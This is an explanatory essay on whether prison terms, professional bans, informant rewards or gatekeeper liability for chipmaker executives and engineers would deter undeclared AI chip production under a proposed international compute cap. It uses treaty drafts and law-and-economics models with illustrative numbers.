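# Personal criminal liability for executives and engineers who run undeclared AI chip production

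## What undeclared chip production would be, and who could be charged for it

Undeclared AI chip production means making AI chips beyond a legal limit, or without reporting them as required to the body that monitors the limit. An AI chip is a processor whose main purpose is to train or run AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. Companies make these chips on silicon wafers in factories called fabs.

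The offence is hypothetical, because as of late November 2026 there appears to be no binding limit anywhere on annual AI chip output. Some researchers have proposed one as part of an international agreement to slow or stop the development of dangerous AI. Such a production cap could leave chipmakers with more demand than they were allowed to meet, and a company could then profit by making more chips than it declared. To prevent this, legislators could provide for fines on the company and for criminal charges against the executive who ordered the extra output, the engineers who ran it, and whoever signed the production report. Would prison terms and professional bans for these people deter undeclared production better than corporate fines? And would courts impose them, given that most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan and only some of the people involved work in the United States?

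### Proposals for a production cap

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips, so people who want governments to be able to halt AI development have focused on them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards AI far smarter than humans as a likely cause of human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation), bring nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres, and track each new chip from the factory to one of those centres.

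Article VI covers chip factories. Under paragraph 1, a Coalition Technical Body coordinates the monitoring of production from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. Paragraph 2 halts AI chip production at any facility where tracking is not feasible or not in place. Under paragraph 7, the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either could block a limit. The draft gives no figure for the limit, only its purpose, which is to leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly while preventing a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and building a superintelligence before anyone could react.

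In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) make a second proposal, a "Compute Pause Button" for large training runs. Their regulatory tools include production quotas, export controls and licensing. Their examples of enforcement after a violation are seizing illicit chips and fining data centres. The two proposals are not fully independent, since Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI.

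*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements and finds production caps in only these two, but some tracking of chip production in six.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a more drastic version, a moratorium on new AI chips, which is in effect a cap of zero. It argues that rival states could easily check for themselves that no new chips were being made, because advanced fabs are few, expensive, large and fragile. It also rates how ready each technique is. Shutting down a fab in a way that outsiders can confirm, from satellite images or electricity use, is rated "high". Inspecting a working fab to confirm that it makes no more than a maximum number of chips is rated only "medium", meaning that significant effort remains. This difference matters for criminal liability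 because a fab that exceeds its quota by a tenth probably looks, from a satellite, much like one that keeps to it, so enforcing any cap above zero would depend heavily on records and on people inside the company.

Governments have so far regulated where AI chips go but not how many are made. A US rule of 16 November 2026 requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for export licences for advanced chips because the US government sees a risk of diversion to China, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The signatories of a declaration reported in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) committed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part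 in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account of the meeting did not mention AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### What an extra chip would be worth

Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen Nvidia H100s, the data-centre GPU they use as their unit of measurement, at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 per chip. At this price, ten thousand undeclared chips would bring in more than $300 million. They would be only about one in two thousand of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, but networked together they could reach the treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day.

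A cap could push the price of AI chips well above the 2025 level. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If the law allowed little more than the replacement of old chips, buyers who had planned on that growth would compete for a nearly fixed supply. The cost of making a chip would change much less than its price, and a company would earn the difference on each chip it made over the cap.

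This might not happen. The MIRI treaty would also outlaw the largest training runs, which would remove much of the legal demand for chips. If buyers wanted no more chips than the cap allowed, manufacturers would not be tempted to exceed it. Undeclared chips would also be harder to sell, because their owner could not openly install them in a monitored data centre, so the customers would have to be willing to break the rules themselves.

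Such customers do seem to exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, worth between $3 billion and $31 billion at the 2025 price. This is evidence that buyers will pay for chips they are not supposed to have. But the smuggled chips were made legally, so it is weak evidence about whether a well-known, publicly listed manufacturer would risk making chips in secret.

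### Penalties in the draft treaty

The MIRI draft contains no penalty for a person who makes too many chips. Its only clause on punishing people and organisations under domestic law, Article IX(1)(b), requires each state to penalise those who conduct restricted research and to pass any laws needed to do so. Article VIII defines restricted research to include advances in fabricating AI chips and in designing faster or more efficient ones. A process engineer who discovered a better way to make AI chips could therefore be punished, but Article IX would not apply if she ran the existing process on ten thousand wafers too many.

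The commentary on Article IX has the same focus. It says penalties may need to be severe and cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosure of nuclear secrets. A footnote suggests extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. The public version of the clause, *Article IX* on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, also covers only restricted research.

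The remaining articles do not provide for charging individuals either. Those on training, existing chips and chip use place duties on states. Article XI(3) lets the Executive Council respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, requiring the state to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions, all directed at the state. Article XII comes closest to reaching individuals. Under it, a country should normally try measures such as asset restrictions and visa bans before sabotage or military force, and a government could direct these measures at a named executive. But they are foreign policy measures that involve no charge or trial. Article XII also applies only to activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The treaty presumes that aim when someone exceeds the training limits without authorisation, but it has no such presumption for chip production,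 so a manufacturer who oversold purely for money could argue that the article did not apply.

A state that joined would presumably need domestic laws to make its chipmakers comply, as the United States passed a statute in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft does not specify what those domestic laws should contain.

The reason for this emphasis fits the present problem badly. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring the engineers who design and manufacture chips, but suggest that monitoring the companies might be cheaper. By their count, the main AI hardware companies employ close to 900,000 people, including 84,000 at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. A small group of rogue engineers would also have trouble building its own fab. That is a good reason to worry less about a rogue group, but it doesn't apply to an established company that decides to exceed its quota,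 because the company already has a fab.

The draft does more to protect employees who report a violation than to punish those who take part in one. Article X(2) covers workers, contractors and suppliers who disclose concealed chips or false declarations in good faith. It voids confidentiality agreements that would silence them, forbids retaliation and requires states to offer them asylum. It is unclear from the text whether an engineer who reported chips they had helped to make could still be prosecuted for that help.

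Koopmanschap and Barten do not address penalties for any of the eight proposals. They leave punishing violations to an agreement's institutions, which are outside their scope. They list as a limitation that they do not specify what response to a detected violation would deter the next one.

### Who inside a chipmaker would take part

Undeclared chips would almost certainly come from known factories. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret fab cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because the necessary plant is too large and complex. The suspects would therefore be the staff of a few identifiable companies.

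Undeclared production would usually involve more than one company. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, but TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors in them. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor comes from three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In a typical case, an executive at the designer might order extra chips, an executive at the manufacturer might accept the order, and a memory company that had no part in the decision might have to supply more HBM.

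Scher and colleagues do not assign duties to particular jobs. The table below is inferred from the production stages in their Article VI and from the usual division of labour in manufacturing. Job titles and responsibilities would differ between companies.

| Post | Part in the extra output | What the person would normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or head of operations | Orders the output, or accepts a customer's order for it | Total orders, revenue and probably the declared figure |
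| Production planner | Schedules wafers and machine time | How many wafers enter the line for each product |
| Process engineer | Keeps the manufacturing steps working | Volumes at certain steps, perhaps not the company's total |
| Purchasing manager | Buys memory and other inputs | Quantities ordered and delivered |
| Test and packaging engineer | Checks the chips and joins processor to memory | The number of working chips |
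| Shipping and sales staff | Dispatch and invoice the chips | Quantities, customers and destinations |
| Signatory of the declaration | Reports output to the authorities | The declared figure and the records behind it |

Some of these people could order or stop the extra production, and others would only carry it out. In a criminal case, it would probably be harder to prove what each person knew than what authority they had. An undeclared wafer is physically identical to a declared one, so a technician at a single machine cannot tell them apart, and even an experienced process engineer may never learn what figure the company reported. The planner sees the total that went in, the test engineer sees the total that came out, and the signatory sees the number reported to the government. A person would need to know two of these numbers to see that they disagree. Prosecutors could therefore likely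 charge only a small fraction of the workforce with knowing participation, and that group will tend to include managers.

Records would help establish who knew. Production schedules, test results, purchase orders, shipping documents and invoices all record the same chips at different points, and the memory supplier keeps its own sales figures. Scher and colleagues recommend monitoring memory production along with processor fabrication and the later steps, which would give inspectors several counts to compare.

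The draft treaty doesn't say which person must sign a declaration, because its reporting duties bind states. Article V, for example, has each government submit a register of its large chip clusters and update it every 90 days. Article VI leaves the methods of production monitoring to an annex that nobody has written. To hold a person responsible for a false declaration, a country would first have to pass a law saying who must sign it.

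### Fines, prison terms and bans

A company pays a corporate fine, so its shareholders ultimately bear the cost. Personal liability means punishing a named individual, for example with a prison term or a personal ban, which bars someone for a set time from a particular post, from managing any company, or from a whole industry. Courts can also fine individuals, but an employer may cover the fine, legal costs or lost income (called indemnification), which makes the penalty close to a corporate fine. An executive must serve a prison term personally, although the company can compensate them for it.

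Any punishment depends on the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers the violation. Punishing an individual also depends on the conviction probability, the chance that prosecutors charge and convict that person once the violation is known. For illustration, if inspectors discovered half of all violations and a planner then had a one-in-five chance of conviction, the planner's overall risk would be one in ten, so even a severe sentence could be only a modest threat.

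The probability of conviction would also depend on the country. Many of the people in the table would work in Taiwan or South Korea, and some in China, which has an emerging supply chain. Scher and colleagues do not expect Taiwan to sign the treaty as an ordinary member. They suggest that it could instead declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors could then count the chips at TSMC, but imprisoning anyone who worked there would still require a Taiwanese criminal statute or a foreign court that could obtain custody of the accused.

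## Economic theory on fining the company and punishing the individual

Economists usually analyse corporate crime by comparing what a violator expects to gain with what they expect to lose. The basic rule, from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), is that a penalty deters a violation when its size (F) multiplied by the probability of suffering it (p) exceeds the gain (G). To deter a violation, a fine must therefore exceed G ÷ p, the break-even fine.

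Suppose a chipmaker could earn $200 million by making more chips than it declares. If inspectors discover one such violation in five (a detection probability of 0.2), the break-even fine is $200 million ÷ 0.2, or $1 billion. With any smaller fine, the company would profit on average, even though it could lose heavily when caught.

This use of the rule assumes that the violator is risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. A smaller threat is enough to deter people who dislike risk, but deterring people who are sure they won't get caught takes a larger one, because deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of the chance of getting caught.

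### The case for fining only the company

A fine costs society very little, since the money only moves from the company to the treasury, but prison uses up resources. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), who studied how to punish companies and their employees for environmental damage, count among these the cost of the prisons, the value of the prisoner's time and the extra cost of the legal process. They treat prison as a second-best option for cases where a person's limited assets, or a legal maximum, keep fines too low to work.

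A company that expects a fine also has a reason to control its own staff, and it can do so more easily than a prosecutor. It can read production records whenever it likes, withhold bonuses and dismiss people without proving anything beyond reasonable doubt. This matters in a fab, where it might be hard to prove in court that a particular planner knew what production figure the company had declared.

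*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the fullest statement of this argument and its limits. In its model, a company pays for all the harm its employees cause, however careful it has been. The company therefore does everything it can to make them careful, and a higher corporate penalty does not improve their behaviour because the company has no other way to influence them.

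### Where a corporate fine falls short

Reinier Kraakman's *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984) gives three reasons why fining a company may not deter violations. The company may lack the assets to pay, it may be unable to punish its staff severely enough, or the violation may be too hard to detect.

Raising a fine beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) calls this the deterrence trap. If the chance of detection is low, the fine needed to cancel the expected gain from the offence may be more than the company can pay. Large fines also harm people who had no part in the offence, such as workers who lose their jobs.

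Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), in *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels*, estimated how large fines would have to be to deter cartels (agreements among competitors to fix prices, restrict output or share out customers). They worked at the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, which prosecutes cartels. They assumed that a cartel expects to raise prices by 10% for six years, that the fine comes two years after the cartel ends, and that its members discount future money at 6% a year. On these assumptions, the members' fines would have to total about twice the annual sales that the cartel affected. In 2007, US companies as a whole had a net worth of about $28.8 trillion, roughly equal to their sales that year, and held $3.6 trillion in cash. A company that sold only the cartel's product could therefore owe about twice its net worth.

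US courts reduce fines for companies that cannot afford them. Werden and his co-authors cite examples including the 2005 plea agreement of Hynix, the memory maker now called SK Hynix.

The largest chip companies could pay the $1 billion fine in the invented example, so the deterrence trap is less of a problem for a small batch of undeclared chips than for a typical cartel. But it becomes a problem again at a larger scale. A million undeclared chips, about 5% of the worldwide stock that Koopmanschap and Barten counted, would sell for about $31 billion at the 2025 price. If $20 billion of that revenue were profit, the break-even fine at a detection probability of 0.2 would be $100 billion. Few governments would try to collect that much from a company that most of the world's electronics depend on.

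Polinsky and Shavell focus on Kraakman's second problem, weak discipline inside the company. The worst a company can usually do to an employee is to dismiss them, withhold their pay and sue them for whatever assets it can find. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an employee whose carelessness could cause an accident costing $500,000. The probability of an accident is 4% if the employee takes no care and 1% if they take care, which costs them $2,000 in effort. Taking care is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000.

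The company tries to encourage care by paying the employee nothing if an accident happens. A careful employee needs $30,000 to make the job worth doing, and to attract one the company must pay $32,323 in a year without an accident. But an employee who takes no care on that contract can expect 96% of $32,323, or $31,030, which is more than the $30,000 a careful employee has left after the cost of the effort. Withholding all pay after an accident is the harshest penalty available to the company, and it is too weak to make the employee take care.

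Now suppose the state can also fine the employee $100,000 after an accident, money the company could not have collected itself. The wage has to rise to $33,333 to make up for the risk. A careless employee can now expect only $28,000, so the employee takes care. The company's total cost per employee, including what it expects to pay for accidents, falls from $50,000 to $38,000. The company would therefore want the state to be able to fine its employees, even though it has to pay them more.

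Polinsky and Shavell extend the argument to prison for cases where even the state cannot collect a large enough fine. In another of their examples, with a harm of $1 million, an employee would need at least $939,000 in collectible assets for the company's own penalties to produce the right level of care. Hardly any production planner has that much, and the sums at stake in undeclared production would be far larger. Because prison is costly to society, their case for it is strongest when courts imprison only those who fell below a clear standard of conduct. People can then avoid prison by meeting the standard, so the state rarely has to carry out the threat.

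Wrongful convictions weaken this case, since people who fear them may avoid useful work as well as harmful work. An obvious source of such errors in chip production is that the share of working chips on a wafer varies, so a fab that starts the right number of wafers for its quota could still exceed it. If a planner could go to prison for that, fabs would probably aim well below the quota. A law that punished only knowing concealment would avoid most of this problem.

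Kraakman's third problem, detection, becomes worse if a fine discourages the company from looking for violations, as Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Internal investigations prevent some violations, but they also produce evidence that the authorities can use against the company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each year that a manager secretly exceeds the quota, that the authorities discover 20% of such cases, and that the fine is $1 billion. The company can expect to pay $20 million a year. Regular audits reduce the chance of a violation to 6%, but the records they create raise the chance of discovery to 50%, so the expected fine rises to $30 million. The company therefore saves $10 million a year in expected fines by not auditing, and doubling the fine would double that saving.

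*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) proposes, as a remedy, setting a high penalty and reducing it for companies that police themselves and report what they find. In the example, reducing the fine to $300 million for a company that audits would bring its expected payment down to $9 million, making auditing financially worthwhile. Such companies would still face a substantial penalty, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) identifies a related danger in professional firms such as accounting firms, where a penalty that threatens to destroy the firm can weaken its members' incentive to monitor one another.

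These weaknesses are reasons to add personal penalties, but they don't show that a government should stop fining companies. Coffee (2022) argues that executives can be deterred but that senior ones are much harder to identify and prosecute. A company that faces punishment has a stronger reason to monitor its staff, report violations and hand over the people responsible. Khanna (2004) suggests that, if corporate wrongdoing is too common, governments should rely less on convicting companies of crimes and more on civil penalties for companies and liability for managers. Coffee and Khanna would both keep some penalty on the company.

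### When the company itself wants the violation

Polinsky and Shavell model an employee who causes an accident that the company would like to prevent. Arlen likewise considers misconduct that the company might otherwise want to stop. Both analyses fit a fab manager who exceeds the quota to meet a sales target and hides it from head office. They fit less well if the chief executive orders the extra output, because the company then has no wish to discipline the people who carry out the order and is more likely to reward them.

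Mullin and Snyder (2005) model this second situation in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*. In their model, the crime benefits the shareholders, while the employee gains nothing from it directly and commits it only because the company pays for it. In one of their real examples, which resembles undeclared production in reverse, US prosecutors charged an electricity company and four current and former executives with shutting power plants to create a false shortage and raise prices in California.

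Mullin and Snyder find that punishing employees as well as fining the company adds deterrence when the company cannot pay a large enough fine. If the company can pay, the benefits of punishing employees are narrower and depend on whether the company can protect its employees from the punishment.

In a middle case, an executive wants the violation but the shareholders would oppose it if they knew the risk. Werden and his co-authors point out that an employee's rewards do not track the company's profits exactly. A bonus may depend on this year's sales, while the company may not be fined until years later, after the executive has left. The executive can therefore still profit from a violation that the fine makes unprofitable for the company.

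### An executive and an engineer

The invented chipmaker illustrates how much personal punishment would be needed. If each participant's conviction probability is 0.4, the overall risk is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08.

The executive who orders the extra output stands to earn a $2 million bonus. The engineer who runs the production gets no bonus but would lose $150,000 by refusing, perhaps through dismissal and several months without work. Under Becker's rule, the executive's penalty must be worth $2 million ÷ 0.08, or $25 million, and the engineer's must be worth $150,000 ÷ 0.08, or about $1.9 million.

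Suppose the law provides for two years in prison, and the engineer and the executive would each give up $1 million to avoid a year there. At a risk of 0.08, the expected cost of the sentence to each is $160,000. That is slightly more than the engineer would lose by refusing, so the engineer refuses, but it is less than a tenth of the executive's bonus, so the executive still tries to go ahead. If the company cannot make the chips without the engineers, deterring them may be enough to prevent production. This is the idea behind Kraakman's later work on gatekeepers, people who can stop a violation by withholding their cooperation.

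The table shows that the result for the engineer is fragile. Every row uses the same bonus, the same loss from refusing and the same two-year sentence.

| Detection probability | Conviction probability | Overall risk | Penalty needed for the executive | Penalty needed for the engineer | Whom two years in prison deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | $25 million | $1.9 million | Engineer |
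| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | $33 million | $2.5 million | Neither |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | $50 million | $3.8 million | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | $10 million | $750,000 | Engineer |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | $5 million | $375,000 | Engineer |

If the conviction probability drops below 0.375, two years in prison no longer deters the engineer, which could easily happen in a country that rarely prosecutes such cases. Better inspection increases the detection probability, which raises the risk to the company and every participant at once. Increasing that probability from 0.2 to 0.5 would also cut the company's break-even fine from $1 billion to $400 million.

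On these assumptions, no improvement in inspection or prosecution would deter the executive, because even if conviction were certain, two years in prison at $1 million a year would only equal the bonus. But $1 million a year is probably too low for a senior executive. Someone who earns $3 million a year loses that much in a year of prison, before counting the loss of liberty. If the executive valued avoiding a year in prison at $5 million, a two-year sentence would be equivalent to losing $10 million. With an 8% chance of serving it, the expected cost would be $800,000, which is still below the bonus.

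The executive would refuse if conviction also ended their career. Eight further years without the $3 million salary would add $24 million, bringing the total to $34 million and the expected cost to about $2.7 million (ignoring interest). Most of this comes from lost earnings, which suggests that a personal ban could matter more than the prison term for highly paid people.

*Antitrust Sanctions* (Ginsburg and Wright, 2010) proposed shorter prison terms for price-fixers followed by a long ban from comparable jobs, with the ban long enough to keep average deterrence the same. Werden and colleagues disagree. They think a lifetime ban might deter less than a year in prison, because a ban works mainly through lost income, while prison takes away both income and liberty. They add that someone would have to monitor a ban for years, perhaps decades, and that bans are hard to apply to people who live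 or work abroad. This last problem is serious for AI chips because many of the likely participants work in Taiwan and South Korea.

The calculation favours bans for executives only because it values liberty at a fixed rate in money. Someone who would accept almost any financial loss to avoid prison would not behave like the executive in the example. Werden and his colleagues say that prosecutors and defence lawyers almost daily meet people who would gladly pay whatever they have to stay out of prison. However, those people already face charges, while an executive deciding whether to order extra wafers faces a distant risk of 8%.

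### How a company can undo a personal penalty

In the example, the engineer refuses by a margin of only $10,000, so a company that stood to gain $200 million could get its chips by offering the engineer a slightly larger bonus.

A company can protect its staff by indemnifying them afterwards or by paying them more in advance for taking the risk. Indemnification is widespread. Mullin and Snyder cite a 2002 survey in which 98% of US companies with more than 500 shareholders had insurance for their directors and officers. State laws generally forbid indemnification for wilful crimes, but companies can sometimes get around this. Some offences require little proof of intent, so a conviction doesn't show that the employee acted in bad faith, and companies don't have to report the payments to the authorities.

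Under US federal law, convicted individuals must pay their own fines unless state law expressly allows the employer to pay. Werden and his co-authors think that employers would usually find a way to pay anyway, for instance through a bonus or a pay rise, so that fining individuals deters very little. Likewise, in Mullin and Snyder's model, a personal fine has exactly the same effect as a fine on the company if the company has ample funds and may reimburse its employees, and the employees can afford the fine.

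Mullin and Snyder find that banning reimbursement usually does more harm than good, because courts sometimes convict innocent people. An honest company that may reimburse its staff pays only in the rare case of a wrongful conviction. If the law forbids reimbursement, the company must instead raise everyone's pay every year to compensate them for the risk of a frightening but unlikely event. In the case that Mullin and Snyder plot, the ban nearly doubles the cost for an honest company but hardly raises it for a guilty one, whose employees are much more likely to be convicted. The contrast would probably be smaller for undeclared chips if guilty companies also usually escaped, as in the example.

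They find one good reason to ban companies from reimbursing employees' penalties. Prosecutors can offer an employee a lower penalty in return for evidence against the company, but the employee gains nothing from this offer if the company will pay the whole penalty.

A company can compensate an employee for a fine more easily than for a prison term. Werden and his co-authors report that a senior executive told a former head of the Antitrust Division that the company could take care of him if only money was at stake, but once his liberty was at stake, "there is nothing that the company can do for me". This is a single anecdote about what a company can do after a conviction, and a company can still pay an executive beforehand for taking the risk.

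Paying engineers to accept the risk of prison can be cheap. Suppose the law raises their sentence to five years, so that its expected cost to each engineer is 0.08 × $5 million, or $400,000. An engineer would lose $150,000 by refusing, so the company must offer each one a little over $250,000. If it needs twenty engineers, the total is about $5 million, or 2.5% of its gain. Adding $25 million to the corporate fine would cost the company the same on average. If employees wanted the same payment for each year of prison they risked, long sentences for engineers would scarcely affect a company's decision.

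In practice the price would probably be higher. Many people dislike large risks, so they would want to be paid more than the average loss, and some would refuse at any price. An unusual bonus also makes the recipient aware that something is wrong, and it leaves a payment record for investigators to find. Each additional person the company tries to buy off could report it instead.

### Prison or rewards for informants

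The possibility of informants is also a reason economists disagree about whether prison is necessary. Werden and his co-authors argue that it is. Besides the problem of uncollectable fines, they say that prison expresses society's condemnation in a way that a fine does not, and that people who join cartels misjudge the risks because they overvalue immediate gains or are too optimistic about escaping detection. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who expects to escape detection will also discount a prison term. Their strongest argument is that the threat of prison gives individuals the most powerful reason to confess, since under leniency the first conspirator to confess and cooperate escapes punishment. Leniency applicants assisted the investigations that led to more than 90% of US cartel fines since 1996.

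Paolo Buccirossi and Giancarlo Spagnolo had already answered an earlier version of the case for prison in *Optimal Fines in the Era of Whistleblowers* (2007). They argue that the usual calculation overstates the necessary fine when governments reward informants. Becker's rule takes the probability of detection as given, but a reward changes it because each participant must worry that another will report first. Deterrence then comes largely from this mistrust, so a much smaller fine is enough.

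The two sides partly agree. Werden and his co-authors cite another chapter by Buccirossi and Spagnolo to support their claim that personal sanctions strengthen deterrence. The two sides disagree about whether a government that can pay informants still needs to imprison anyone.

At the invented chipmaker, an engineer's risk of conviction is 0.08 before anyone has discovered the violation. A two-year sentence would be equivalent to losing $2 million, so immunity is worth 0.08 × $2 million, or $160,000. An engineer who would lose $150,000 in pay by reporting the company has almost no reason to come forward. After inspectors have discovered the violation, the risk of conviction rises to 0.4 and immunity is worth $800,000. In this example, the threat of prison helps prosecutors build a case they already have more than it helps them find a new one. A longer sentence would make confessing before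 discovery more attractive.

Now suppose that the government pays the first informant 10% of the fine. Even if the fine is only $250 million, the reward is $25 million. If twenty people know about the extra chips, the company would have to pay each of them $25 million to stay silent. That comes to $500 million, more than twice what it would gain from the chips, so it should expect someone to report. If this raised the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the break-even fine would fall from $1 billion to $250 million, which is much easier to collect.

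Rewards might lead an employee to exaggerate the evidence, or to join a violation in order to report it later. For a reward to work, an engineer in Taiwan or China would have to trust a foreign government or a treaty body to pay it, and to protect them and their family afterwards. The approach also comes from research on cartels, where each company has an incentive to betray the others. Undeclared production might involve a single chipmaker, its customer and a memory supplier, all of whom profit from silence, so most of the potential informants would be employees.

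Whether the company can profitably match the reward therefore depends on how many people know. If only three people knew, it could pay each of them $25 million, or $75 million in total, and keep $125 million of its gain. Three is probably too few for AI chips, because the extra output would have to pass through planning, testing, packaging and shipping. But a company that expected its staff to be offered rewards would have a strong reason to divide the work so that very few of them could compare actual production with the declared total.

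## Theory on punishing those who could have refused to take part

Dividing the work in this way would also weaken deterrence that relies on punishing people who could have refused to help. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when such punishment makes sense. His gatekeepers are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of the violation. The usual example is an auditor. A listed company in the United States must publish accounts certified by an independent accountant, so an accountant who suspects fraud can block their publication by declining to sign.

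Refusing is different from reporting. Cunningham's *Beyond Liability* (2007) explains that a gatekeeper who cannot persuade a company to correct a false statement may resign without telling anyone outside, while a whistleblower goes to the authorities or the public. If a production planner refuses to schedule extra wafers but tells nobody outside the company, the executive can ask another planner, and inspectors learn nothing from the refusal.

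Governments can also reward reports more easily than refusals. Alzola (2017) writes in *Beware of the Watchdog* that Kraakman thought the law should punish gatekeepers who fail rather than pay those who succeed, because outsiders can't verify that someone quietly prevented a violation. An engineer who wanted a reward for refusing would have to prove that someone had given the order.

How well a threat of punishment deters gatekeepers also depends on how the state pursues the main wrongdoer. In the dissertation chapter *Gatekeepers as Precaution Takers*, Huang considers a government that raises the main wrongdoer's penalty and spends less on detection, so that the wrongdoer's expected punishment stays the same. Gatekeepers who should have refused then have less to fear, because fewer violations come to light. In the earlier example, halving the detection probability meant that a two-year sentence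 no longer deterred the engineer. Huang adds that a refusal does the wrongdoer little harm if the law does not punish attempts. If asking the first planner were already a crime, an executive would have more reason not to ask at all.

### When gatekeeper liability works

Kraakman argues that gatekeeper liability is likely to succeed only under four conditions:

1. The penalties that a government can realistically impose do not deter the main wrongdoers.
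2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse.
3. A gatekeeper can reliably block the violation, even if the wrongdoer looks for someone else.
4. The law can get gatekeepers to detect violations at a reasonable cost.

Huang summarises the point about incentives differently, saying that suitable gatekeepers already have some reason to refuse, such as a reputation to protect. Both versions can be true if that reason is too weak on its own to make them refuse.

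The case for gatekeeper liability is stronger for large violations, whoever the gatekeeper is, because whether ordinary penalties fail depends mainly on the size of the violation. A large chipmaker could pay a fine big enough to deter it from making a small batch of undeclared chips, so punishing gatekeepers might add little. But it probably could not pay a fine big enough to deter it from making a million.

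Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, doubts that anyone can make a convincing case for gatekeeper liability. It has to deter wrongdoing more efficiently than punishing companies and the individuals who break the law, and he thinks the conditions for that are too many and too complex to establish easily. He is writing about banks, lawyers and accountants who face lawsuits over securities fraud. A government that wanted to imprison salaried engineers would presumably need stronger evidence.

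### Who could stop the extra chips

A process engineer would be a poor gatekeeper in most fabs, because colleagues can usually keep a manufacturing process going once it is running well. The law could still give engineers a reason to refuse. They have little reason now, since refusing risks their job and prevents no personal loss. Suppose a company needs one willing engineer, twenty are qualified, and each would independently refuse with a probability of 90%. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the company has about an 88% chance of finding someone. But it would ask nearly nine people on average before finding one or running out, and each person who refused could report it.

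In practice the company might not need anyone to take part knowingly, because few engineers could tell that a wafer was undeclared. A law could reduce this problem cheaply by requiring an authorisation number on the electronic record of every batch of AI wafers. Anyone who handled a batch without a number would then know that something was wrong. A company could still reuse or forge numbers, but somebody would have to enter them.

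The production planner is better placed than the engineer to notice the extra output, since the planner already knows the wafer starts and would need only the quota to compare them with. Refusal would delay the extra output, but probably not for long, because a head of operations can give the job to someone else and may be able to change the schedule personally. Like the engineer, the planner has a salary to lose and no stake in whether the company obeys the cap.

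The officer who signs the production declaration cannot stop production, but can make the extra output very difficult to hide. If the law names one post whose holder must sign, a missing signature alerts inspectors immediately. On the same assumption that nine people in ten would refuse, the company has a 10% chance of getting the signature, compared with an 88% chance of getting the engineering work done. It could improve its chances by replacing the officer with someone more compliant, so the law would also need to require the company to report and explain any change. The officer can compare wafer starts, memory purchases and test results at modest cost, and already has some reason to be careful because a false declaration would carry their name. Of the five people and firms considered here, this officer comes closest to meeting Kraakman's conditions.

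An outside packaging firm depends on the chipmaker for revenue. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, observes that this kind of dependence weakens gatekeepers such as auditors, whose clients can take their business elsewhere. Companies that others cannot do without make much stronger gatekeepers. US regulators already require some large companies to police their business partners. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, makes BP audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, and an operator that loses BP's business may not survive.

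By this reasoning, a packaging firm could stop production only if the chipmaker had no packaging lines of its own and rival firms had no spare capacity. The firm would know how many chips it had packaged, but if the chipmaker used several firms, none would know the total. A rule that firms could package only chips with an official certificate would mostly solve this.

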